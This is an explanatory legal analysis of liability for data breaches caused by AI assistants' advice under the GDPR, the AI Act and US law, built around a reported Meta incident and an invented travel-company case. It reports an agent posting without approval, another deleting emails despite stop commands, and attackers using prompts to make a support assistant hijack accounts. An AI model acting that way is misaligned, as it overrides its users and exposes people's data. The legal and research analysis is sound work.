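# Legal responsibility for data-protection breaches caused by following an AI assistant's advice

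## The problem, the parties and the laws involved

Many organisations let their staff put everyday technical questions to an AI assistant, a language-model system that answers questions and recommends steps. Some of the answers are wrong, and an employee who follows one can expose personal data to people who have no right to see them. A lawyer, regulator or judge then has to decide who is legally responsible. Several bodies of law apply, and they do not all make the same party responsible. Legislators and courts developed most of them for other situations, such as a stolen customer database or a faulty machine.

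### The incident at Meta

A real example occurred at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in March 2026. Jyoti Mann (2026) reconstructed it in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* from internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. An agent is an assistant that can also act by itself, such as by posting a message or running a command. The agent produced the analysis, then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

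The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a summary of The Information's report, says a second employee followed the agent's bad advice, after which systems holding sensitive company and user data were open to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* says instead that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

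Meta confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled". In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent only answered a question, that a disclaimer in the footer marked the answer as automated, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the incident by making other checks. This account outlines a legal argument that the cause was a human failure to check. The argument does little for Meta, because the engineer works for Meta, but it would be much more useful to a separate company that had sold Meta the agent.

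Later accounts differ on what the agent did. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the content of the post itself opened access to the data, so that engineers who came across it could see far more than they should. VentureBeat describes an agent with valid credentials and privileged access, but acknowledges that nobody has publicly explained the exposure in forensic detail. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) states that the agent gave inaccurate advice and also acted without approval.

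The confusion may well start with The Information's opening sentence, which attributes the exposure to an agent "taking action without approval". A few lines later, it becomes clear that the unapproved action was the forum post. Mann's version deserves the most weight, because Mann had seen the incident report, whereas ComplexDiscovery relied on other outlets' stories, including VentureBeat's. Clayton's statement is also consistent with Mann's version, although Clayton had an interest in saying so. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, also concludes that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. This matters in law because, if the agent changed the access settings itself, no human decision came between the software and the exposure, and much of the argument about the engineer's carelessness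 no longer applies.

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the EU's main data-protection statute, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The definition does not require misuse, so Meta's reply that nobody mishandled user data does not settle whether a breach occurred.

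The Irish regulator has read the definition of a personal data breach broadly. In September 2024 it closed its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, which concerned Facebook passwords. The law firm Matheson explains in *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of "Personal Data Breach"* that Meta had inadvertently stored the passwords in readable form on internal systems, against its own security policy, where its employees could have accessed them. The regulator treated this as a personal data breach, found several violations of the GDPR and fined the company €91 million. On that reading, two hours of open access inside a company could be a breach even if nobody looked at the data. ComplexDiscovery's inference that the March incident triggered no duty to notify is therefore premature, at least for Europe, though that duty also depends on the risk to the people concerned. It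 is not public whether the exposed data included any Europeans' data.

### Deployer, vendor and employee

Three parties can be at fault in such a case. The deployer is the organisation that uses the assistant in its work. The employee works for the deployer and acts on the assistant's advice. The vendor is the company that develops or sells the assistant. It is the "provider" under the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, and the "manufacturer" under product-liability law. The breach affects the data subjects, the people whom the personal data are about, who usually do not know that the assistant exists.

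The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Meta as both developer and deployer of the system in *Incident 1471*. The entry dates the incident to 18 March, the day Meta confirmed it, but The Information placed it in the week before. Meta therefore had no outside supplier of the assistant to blame or sue. Most of the difficult questions concern how to divide the loss between a deployer and the outside vendor that sold it the assistant.

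The GDPR classifies the parties by their role in processing personal data. A controller decides why and how the data are processed, and a processor processes them on a controller's behalf. Buying or selling the assistant does not automatically make a party either one.

### What the assistant did with the data

Cases also differ in how close the assistant came to the data. In advice-only use, the assistant recommends a step, a person carries it out, and the assistant never handles the exposed data. According to The Information's account, the forum incident was advice-only, even though Meta's agent was capable of more. The agent did act by posting without approval, but a person made the change that exposed the data.

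An assistant may also read the personal data itself, because the deployer has connected it to a mailbox or an employee pastes customer records into a question. This can lead to privacy problems like those Meta employees have reported with the company's newer agent, Muse. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) describes an employee who said Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Other employees feared that Muse was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to internal posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). These reports and fears do not establish what Muse had read or how.

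In the remaining case, the assistant carries out the step itself. In April 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts by using plain text prompts to get Meta's support assistant to link the accounts to email addresses they supplied. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' public disclosures, again records Meta as both deployer and provider. No employee decided whether to follow the assistant's advice. The same was true in February, when Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to her email. The agent deleted more than 200 messages while Yue sent it commands to stop, according to ComplexDiscovery.

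Advice-only use is the hardest of these for the law and is the main subject here. The vendor never holds the data, which weakens any claim that depends on handling them, and an employee decides whether to follow the advice. The vendor is more involved with the data when the assistant reads them, and the employee has a smaller role, sometimes none, when the assistant acts. The same product can be used in all these ways in a single day, so an investigator has to classify each event from its logs rather than from the product's description.

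### Four kinds of consequence

"Who is responsible?" can mean four things, and the answers may name different parties.

A regulator can impose a fine to punish and deter, but the money does not compensate anyone. Under recital 150 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), the regulator sets the amount case by case, considering the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, its consequences, and what the company did to prevent or limit them.

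Data subjects can claim compensation for damage they have suffered. Compensation depends on what happened to each person rather than on how badly the company behaved, so a company may face a large fine even when few individuals can show a loss.

A company that has paid can seek recourse, which means claiming back some or all of the money from another company that shares responsibility. Article 82 of the GDPR has its own rule for this. Where several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and each bears some responsibility for the damage, each owes the data subject the entire sum. The one that pays in full may claim back the others' shares. This rule applies only among controllers and processors, so a deployer whose vendor is neither must rely on its contract or on general liability law.

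The employer can also discipline the employee, with a warning or at worst dismissal. Employment law governs this, and the outcome depends on what the employer could reasonably expect of that person, given their training and the tools it had told them to use.

### What each body of law can do

Five bodies of law can produce these consequences.

- The GDPR lets data-protection authorities fine controllers and processors, and it gives data subjects a right to compensation from them.
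- The AI Act puts duties on vendors and deployers, which public authorities enforce with fines, but it creates no right to compensation for people who suffer harm.
- EU product-liability law makes a manufacturer compensate people for certain kinds of damage from a defective product, careless or not, and for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 it expressly covers software.
- US state privacy law lets state attorneys general pursue companies that lack reasonable security or fail to give notice of a breach, and in California it also lets residents sue over the theft of certain unencrypted data.
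- US tort law, the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs, lets people who have suffered harm sue a careless deployer or vendor, and in most states lets the court divide the fault between them.

Two of the European texts are changing. One is the AI Act, and the regulation amending it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment's main effect for businesses is to give them more time to meet the duties for "high-risk" systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act still covers both vendors and deployers.

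The present GDPR applies until the EU institutions adopt amendments to it. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position on proposed amendments on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions.

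### An invented case

Meta's incident is a poor guide to who would pay whom, because Meta built its own agent and has published little about what went wrong. A hypothetical case with two separate companies and fixed figures allows a fuller answer.

A travel company with an annual turnover of €200 million pays a vendor €60,000 a year for an AI assistant. One of the company's engineers maintains a reporting job, a program that turns stored records into regular reports. The job has stopped working because it cannot read one of the company's storage folders, and the engineer asks the assistant why. The assistant recommends opening the folder to everyone. The engineer changes the setting and the job runs again, but the folder is now open to anybody on the internet. Giving read access to the reporting job alone would have fixed the fault without exposing anything.

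The folder holds the unencrypted names and passport numbers of 30,000 people in Germany and 10,000 in California. It stays open for nine days, during which one outsider downloads the data.

Turnover and the length of the exposure affect the size of any GDPR fine. Software contracts commonly tie the vendor's liability cap, the most the customer can recover from it, to the fees the customer pays. A cap of one year's fees would come to €1.50 for each person affected. The missing encryption counts against the company in Europe and makes private lawsuits possible in California. Because someone outside the company has downloaded the passport numbers, the company cannot give the reply that Meta gave in March.

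This is a case of advice-only use, because the engineer described the error without pasting in customer records and the assistant had no access to the folder. Small changes to the facts would put it in a different category. If the engineer had copied a page of passport numbers into the question, the vendor's systems would have processed personal data before anyone opened the folder. If the assistant had been permitted to alter the storage settings and had done so, the engineer might have learned of the change only after the download.

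## Establish how the advice led to the exposure

Every legal test in the travel company's case depends on what the engineer asked, what the assistant answered, and what happened between the answer and the download, so someone has to establish these facts first. Regulators and courts will use them for different purposes. For example, a warning in the answer may count against the company when a regulator sets a fine, and may help the vendor in a lawsuit.

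EU law already makes companies collect some of this. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, tells companies in *Personal data breaches* (2025) to document the facts, effects and remedial action for every breach in a register that the regulator can inspect. Its notification template (2026) also has sections for when the breach happened and was detected, how many people and records it concerned, and what security measures were in place. A company could complete both the register and the template and still lose the conversation with the assistant, so it should save that conversation separately and quickly.

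### Records to secure

The company holds most of the records below, but the vendor may hold the only full copy of the conversation and the only reliable record of the model version. If the vendor refuses to hand them over, a court can order disclosure in some cases.

| Record | What it helps to prove | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the rest of the conversation | What the engineer told the assistant | Whether the engineer mentioned passports, or that the folder had to stay private |
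| The full answer, with its warnings | What the assistant recommended, and with what caution | Whether it also offered the safe fix, read access for the reporting job alone |
| Model version, system instructions and memory settings | Which product gave the answer, and who configured it | Whether the company's own instructions favoured quick fixes |
| Permissions in force | Who was able to make the change | That the assistant could not reach the folder and the engineer could open it alone |
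| Change log | Who changed what, and when | That the engineer opened the folder after reading the answer |
| Review record | Whether a person or a program checked the change | Whether anyone approved it, and what they saw |
| Access log | Who read the data, and when | On which of the nine days the outsider downloaded the files |
| Alerts and incident reports | When the company discovered the exposure | How long the company knew before it closed the folder |

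The timing of the advice matters as much as its content. If the change log shows that the engineer opened access to the folder at 10:05 and asked the assistant at 10:20, the advice did not cause the exposure. The same records would probably show whether Meta's agent changed any access settings itself.

Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor way to establish what it originally advised. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), which used a model to turn plain-language access policies into working rules, warns that repeated runs on the same policy can give different results. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026), a study of cloud configuration files, notes that vendors also change hosted models without notice.

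Some assistants store notes about a user and use them in later conversations, a setting that is easy to overlook. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT and Gemini had stored notes of a user's preference for insecure methods. Both models then produced vulnerable code more often. Warnings rose less than vulnerable answers did, by 5.4 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14.0 for Gemini. The answers rarely disclosed that memory had influenced them, so an investigator who saves only the visible conversation may miss part of the cause.

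### The links from question to discovery

The chain from the engineer's problem to the stolen passport numbers has six links: the question, the advice, its acceptance, the missing check, the exposure and the discovery. For each link, the investigator asks what would have happened without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. The test rules out links that made no difference, but several links can pass it, so it does not identify a single responsible party.

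If the engineer had not asked the assistant, the reporting job would still have been broken, and the engineer would have looked for a fix somewhere else. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early study by Acar and colleagues in which developers who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. Where the engineer usually looks for fixes is therefore evidence of whether the exposure would have happened without the assistant's advice.

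The advice clearly passes the test, because nothing suggests that the engineer would have refused to limit access to the reporting job. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe a milder form of the same error, in which a policy that lets "the assigned nurse" see a record becomes a rule that lets every nurse see it. The engineer could not have detected the mistake by seeing that the job ran again. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on 17 cloud set-ups and found that a configuration's validity, ability to run and security are partly independent.

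The investigator needs to know what the engineer understood the advice to mean when accepting it. "Open the folder to everyone" could mean everyone in the company or everyone on the internet. An engineer who thought it meant the company misread an ambiguous answer, but one who thought it meant the internet knowingly made the folder public. The engineer should give a statement early, before learning which account would suit them better.

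The missing check could have been a second engineer's approval or an automatic scan. Scanners compare a configuration with a list of security rules, so an investigator can run the engineer's change through a scanner the company owned, or could have installed, and see whether it raises an alarm. It is harder to say what a human reviewer would have noticed. Shaw argues that short pieces of configuration get the least careful review because they look obviously correct, which is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

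Making the folder public exposed passport numbers only because the company stored them there unencrypted and had no general block on public folders. The company had made both choices before the engineer asked the assistant for advice. If it had encrypted the files and stored the key elsewhere, the outsider would have downloaded unreadable files.

The timing of discovery cannot have caused the exposure, but it determined how long the exposure lasted. The download date in the access log settles whether earlier discovery would have protected the data. A daily check from the second day onwards would have prevented a download on the eighth day. If the outsider downloaded the files on the first day, the check would only have shortened the exposure.

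### How often assistants give insecure advice

The published tests are similar to the invented case but do not match it, because most of them evaluate code or configuration files rather than answers to someone with a broken program.

Shaw's study is the most useful because it includes a human comparison. It covers infrastructure as code, meaning files that describe a cloud set-up, which software then builds exactly as written. Shaw gave 100 tasks to 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shaw then ran three scanners over the 1,196 resulting files and 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner findings per component as the human ones. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, in files with a single component. It was 1.4 in files with 20 or more components, where the difference was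 not statistically significant.

By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 tasks called for an insecure state, such as a server with an open port, so the ratios partly reflect the models following instructions. Without those tasks, every configuration still did worse than the human files, with ratios from 2.4 to 4.2 depending on the model and on who classified the tasks. The travel company's engineer asked only for something that worked, and Shaw counted just 15 tasks of that kind. The ratio for them was 4.0 under Shaw's classification and 2.5 under an outside auditor's. The people who wrote the human files were also working on different tasks, and a scanner finding means only that a file breaks a rule, which an attacker may or may not be able to exploit.

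*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89 infrastructure tasks written for the study to invite insecure code. Only 7% of the outputs were secure. GPT-4o gave insecure code without any warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini did so in 56%. Asking for "secure" code cut those shares to 44% and 34%. Both models are now old and the tasks were deliberately difficult, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an everyday rate.

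There is little evidence on access rights specifically. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Claude 372 access policies with one plain instruction each, and it returned working code for 77. Among those 77, five policies limited users to seeing their own records, and Claude dropped that condition in three. It also wrote faulty prohibitions in five of the eight policies that contained them. These numbers are too small to support an error rate, but they show that the type of error in the invented case does occur.

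Security failure rates of around half are common for AI-generated code in general. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 48.4% of outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.4% from GPT-4o, the lowest and highest rates among seven models given 500 prompts each. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which covers 11 newer models and 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate at 68%, and six of the others passed only 50–53%. Veracode sells security testing and so benefits from alarming figures, but its figures are in line with the others. Pass rates also vary widely by type of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of just 15% for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser.

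Published code appears to have flaws less often than code from security tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2026) found a detectable flaw in 12.1% of 7,703 public repository files whose authors credited an AI tool. This is probably mostly because test designers choose tasks where security can go wrong, while real projects contain a lot of harmless code and people correct some flaws before publishing.

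In *HelpBench*, the closest test of advice in words, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) put 450 privacy and security questions, adapted from Reddit posts, to 18 models five times each. They scored the 40,500 answers against lists of points drawn up by experts. The average score was 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. By model, the share of answers below 65% ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. The questions came from consumers with problems such as a hacked account, so the results may not apply to an engineer's question about storage.

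Older studies found the same problem. *GenSIaC* (2025) reports that Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), Sajadi, Le and colleagues gave 300 programming questions containing vulnerable code to Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models warned about the vulnerabilities in only 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

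The saved answer proves that the advice in the invented case was wrong, so none of these rates is needed to prove it. If the answer were lost and the company had only the engineer's word for it, the rates would make the engineer's account believable but would not confirm it. They are also relevant to what the vendor and the company should have expected, which matters for foreseeability in a US negligence claim.

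### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: acting on incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. The travel company's engineer may have made both, by opening the folder and by not noticing that it had become public.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like the invented case. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on three tasks and then, without warning, deliberately bad advice on two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, many despite their doubts.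 One, who had no experience with firewalls, followed the instructions while reporting "little confidence in their correctness". The sample was small, and because participants had no internet access and had been told to consult the chatbot, the share who complied would probably be lower in an ordinary office.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

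Evidence about professionals is more mixed. Jost and colleagues had 159 developers build a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI at all. They found no significant difference in security between the groups, though more experienced programmers wrote safer code. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. The researchers had told everyone to pay attention to security, which may have affected the result. *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a lab study with 21 participants, found that people using AI assistants put convenience before security, but that explicit security instructions could change this. The travel company's engineer was trying to restart a report and had no such instruction.

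*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. A company that blames automation bias for its engineer's decision therefore has weaker support than the nine-to-four count suggests, although an engineer who looks after reports is not necessarily an expert in cloud permissions.

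Researchers have tested whether explanations and warnings reduce over-reliance on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two such studies. In one, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, although people relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or inconsistencies were visible. In the other, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, and that people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

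Experiments like these can show that the engineer's behaviour was ordinary, but they cannot show that automation bias caused it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, explains that one careful way to measure the bias is to count the correct first judgements that people abandon after receiving wrong advice. In a real incident, there is usually no record of a first judgement. There would be one if, for example, the engineer had proposed in the conversation to give access to the reporting job alone and the assistant had argued against it.

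### Changing the facts

If the engineer didn't mention that the folder held passports, the vendor will say that the assistant could not have known the stakes. The investigator can test this by putting the original question to the same model version many times, with and without a sentence about passports, and comparing the answers. If adding the sentence reliably produces the narrow fix, the omission contributed to the exposure. The original advice would still be unsound, because the narrow fix would have worked whatever the folder held. The omission is a better excuse for the lack of a warning. The company's own settings also matter, because the company could have used them to tell the assistant in advance that its storage contained personal data.

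If the answer instead carried a warning, its wording and position matter more than its existence. "This will make the folder readable by anyone on the internet" describes the danger, and an engineer who read it and went ahead made an informed choice. A footer saying that AI can make mistakes, like the disclaimer Meta pointed to after its incident, applies to every answer and doesn't identify the danger in this one. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see the same disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it, or may even take it as a sign that the system can be trusted. If there was no warning, the company will argue that one would have stopped the engineer. The 400-person experiment gives that argument only modest support, because it tested general cautions on puzzles, and a specific warning about public access could well work better.

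A vendor may also argue, plausibly, that a colleague would have given the same advice. *TerraProbe* (Vo et al., 2026) found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5% of the repositories it surveyed for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what the law compares the advice with. If the assistant had given no answer, the engineer would have asked the colleague and opened the folder anyway, so the advice made no difference. A correct answer, however, would have kept the passports private. Fault-based rules usually compare what a party did with what a careful party would have done, which favours comparison with a correct answer. The colleague's likely answer then bears mainly on whether the advice was careless.

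Shaw's ratios do not give the probability that a particular colleague would have opened this folder, because Shaw counted rule violations of every kind in files written for different purposes. A lawyer who relied on them would also reach opposite conclusions depending on file size. In the smallest files, models produce 4.9 times as many findings as people, so 3.9 of every 4.9 findings, or about 80%, are in excess of the human rate. That would suggest a colleague would more likely than not have avoided the mistake. In the largest files the ratio is 1.4, which puts the excess at only 29% and suggests the reverse. The company could get better evidence by giving the engineer's original question to several of its other engineers, without telling them what happened, and seeing what they recommend.

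## Decide each party's role under the GDPR

The GDPR assigns duties by role. The travel company is the controller of the passport numbers, and the engineer acts under its authority. When the assistant is used only for advice, the vendor is neither controller nor processor of the exposed data, so it owes the data subjects nothing under the GDPR, however much its product contributed to the exposure.

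A party has a role only for particular operations on particular data. The vendor can be a processor of the engineer's account details and have no role for the passports. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that a party's role depends on the specific processing and on who has real influence over its purposes and means. A contract does not necessarily settle that role. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same basic roles, so the ICO's views are useful in the travel company's case but do not bind an EU regulator.

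### The controller

Article 4(7) defines a controller as whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing". Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), the controller must decide the essential means, such as which data to process, for how long, and who can access them. It can leave non-essential means, such as the choice of software or detailed security measures, to a processor.

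The travel company meets this test whether the assistant advises, reads the data or acts. It collected the passport numbers for its own business and chose to keep them in that folder. Opening the folder was also processing, because the GDPR defines processing to include making data available. The engineer made the change, but did so to run the company's reports, with permissions the company had granted.

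The company has most reason to dispute this when the assistant changes the setting itself, since nobody at the company then decided to open the folder. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reject that defence in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They start from Article 5(2), which makes the controller responsible for complying with the data-protection principles and for demonstrating that it does. They argue that a controller makes a decision about the purposes and means of processing when it adopts a system able to choose its own steps. The system's later actions are part of carrying out that decision, so the controller remains responsible for them.

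The reasoning is persuasive, but the enforcement cases that Reed and colleagues cite support it unevenly. None of the three organisations involved had bought a general-purpose assistant from someone else. Two ran their own systems: OpenAI, which Italy's regulator temporarily stopped from offering ChatGPT in 2023, and Clearview AI, which had collected over three billion facial images. The third, the Dutch tax authority, is closer to a deployer. Its scoring system marked benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the Dutch regulator rejected its argument that no human had decided to discriminate.

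Regulators' recent guidance on agents supports the same conclusion. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report setting out early views, says that an agent has no legal standing of its own, so the organisation using it stays responsible for the processing and cannot blame the software for a mistake. An organisation may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but it still decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, treats an agent's degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law-firm commentary, concludes that technical autonomy does not change who is the controller or processor.

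This argument isn't needed when the assistant only gives advice, because a person makes the final decision. Reed and colleagues accept that people may come to approve an assistant's suggestions automatically, but they hold the organisation responsible for preventing this through training and procedures.

### Joint controllers

Article 26 applies where "two or more controllers jointly determine the purposes and means of processing". The parties do not need a formal agreement. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice held that separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the processing.

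The vendor's position outside the GDPR is easiest to challenge here, because the assistant recommended who should be able to open the folder, and access is on the EDPB's list of essential means. If thousands of engineers follow the same assistant's advice, its vendor may affect how companies handle data more than any one of those companies does. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) raised the same concern in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, when the EDPB consulted on its draft guidelines. They asked it to clarify how technology providers influence the purposes and means of processing, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power.

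The vendor could be a joint controller even if it never saw the passports. The Court has repeatedly held that a joint controller need not have access to the data, and its main rulings have extended joint control well beyond companies that hold the records.

| Ruling | Joint controller | How it influenced the processing | What it wanted from the processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtschaftsakademie (2018) | A company with a Facebook fan page | Set criteria for Facebook's visitor statistics | Statistics to help promote its activities |
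| Jehovan todistajat (2018) | A religious community | Organised door-to-door preaching, during which members took notes on people | The spread of its faith |
| Fashion ID (2019) | An online clothes shop | Embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook | Publicity for its goods |
| IAB Europe (2024) | An advertising trade body | Set rules for recording and sharing users' consent choices | Growth of its members' advertising business |

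The organisations in all four cases had their own purposes in the processing. That includes IAB Europe, the most worrying case for a vendor because the trade body only wrote rules that other companies applied to the data. In Jehovan todistajat, the Court described a controller as someone who influences the processing "for his own purposes" and thereby takes part in determining its purposes and means. The assistant's vendor, by contrast, receives €60,000 a year whether the folder is open or closed, and it gains nothing from the storage or disclosure of passport numbers.

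A claimant could answer that the fee is a commercial interest, and that a commercial advantage was enough in Fashion ID. But the shop's advantage in that case came from the transfer of visitors' data itself. Under the EDPB guidelines, a party that is merely paid for a service and has no purpose of its own in the processing is not a joint controller.

The vendor also had less control than IAB Europe, which could suspend members that broke its rules, whereas the engineer was free to ignore the assistant. This difference alone would not be decisive, since the religious community was a joint controller even though it had not given its members written instructions. But the community organised the preaching and knew that members took notes, while the vendor did not know that the travel company kept passports in the folder.

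The objection therefore fails on the facts of the invented case. None of these rulings concerned advice, however, and the answer could differ for a vendor with more influence and a stake in the data. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on the Concepts of Controller and Processor* notes that parties may jointly determine the means when one sets up a standardised tool and the others can also configure it. If the vendor had set the storage defaults and used customers' records to improve its own products, it would be much closer to being a joint controller. Even then, under Fashion ID, it would be a joint controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it helped to determine.

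### The processor

Under Article 4(8), a processor is a separate party that "processes personal data on behalf of the controller". When the AI assistant only gives advice, its vendor is not a processor of the exposed data because it does nothing with that data.

In a similar case in the EDPB guidelines, a company hires an outside IT specialist to fix a software bug. The specialist is neither a processor nor a controller, because any access to personal data would be purely incidental. A firm that provides general IT support, however, is a processor if the work inevitably gives it systematic access to personal data. The travel company's assistant had even less access to personal data than the bug-fixing specialist, because it never entered the company's systems.

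The AEPD applies similar reasoning to the outside services that an agent uses. A service that receives no personal information and cannot link a request to a user has no data-protection role, but one that links requests to a user, for example to remember earlier conversations, is a processor. The engineer probably logged in to the assistant, so the vendor is likely to be a processor of the engineer's data. That role requires the vendor to protect the engineer's data, but it creates no duty towards the 40,000 people whose passport numbers were in the folder.

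Recital 78 of the GDPR says that producers "should be encouraged to take into account the right to data protection" when they design products that process personal data. A recital helps to interpret the binding articles but does not create a duty. Article 25, which requires data protection by design, binds only controllers. The ICO report says that suppliers should make sure their systems suit customers and their tasks, but it is not formal guidance and does not give a supplier a legal role that it otherwise lacks.

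As a result, a data-protection authority cannot fine the vendor for the exposure, and the people affected have no GDPR claim against it. Reed and colleagues criticise this kind of outcome because it makes users of AI systems answer for risks they may be unable to understand or control. They suggest regulating suppliers, either directly or through contracts and guidance on what information users should obtain from them. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, funded the research, but the proposals would add to the burdens on companies like it.

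### When the vendor receives personal data

The vendor's role changes once its systems handle personal data from the travel company, but only for that data. The travel company remains the controller of the folder in every row below.

| Change to the invented case | Vendor's role | What the role covers |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer pastes a page of passport numbers into the question | Processor | That page |
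| The assistant runs on the vendor's servers and reads the folder | Processor | The records it reads |
| The assistant runs on the vendor's servers and opens the folder itself | Processor | The records it handles and the change of access |
| The assistant runs entirely on the company's own servers | None | Nothing, even if the assistant opens the folder |
| The vendor keeps the pasted page to train its models | Controller | The kept copy and its use in training |

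If an engineer pastes a page of passport numbers into a question, the GDPR applies to the vendor's handling of that page. The vendor must keep the page secure and tell the company if the vendor itself suffers a breach. The pasted page does not make the vendor responsible for the exposed folder, and it makes the vendor a defendant for the whole incident only if the vendor's handling of the page contributed to the harm. An engineer can also send personal data without noticing, for example in an error message that includes a customer's name.

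Connecting the assistant to the folder matters more, because the vendor then processes the same records that the outsider later downloads. Article 28(3) requires a processor to inform the controller immediately if, in its opinion, an instruction infringes the GDPR. If the engineer tells a connected assistant to make a folder of passports public, the company can argue that the vendor should have warned it. The vendor will reply that none of its staff saw the instruction, so it had no opinion. It is unclear whether an automated system's assessment could count as the vendor's opinion.

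Whether the vendor has a role can depend on where the software runs. When an agent runs entirely locally, the AEPD sees no need to analyse the responsibility of anyone but the controller. If two companies used the same assistant and it made the same mistake for both, only the company using the vendor's servers would therefore have a processor to pursue.

An assistant that can take actions can also exceed its instructions. Hunton Andrews Kurth explains that a processor may choose suitable technical means, but breaks the GDPR once it departs from its instructions and decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 28(10), it then counts as a controller for that processing. This rule is unlikely to help the travel company if it asked the assistant to repair the reporting job and allowed it to alter storage settings, because the changes served the company's purpose and used permissions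 the company had granted. The company's argument would be stronger if it had blocked such changes and the assistant had bypassed the block. Even then, the vendor could argue that it had no purpose of its own.

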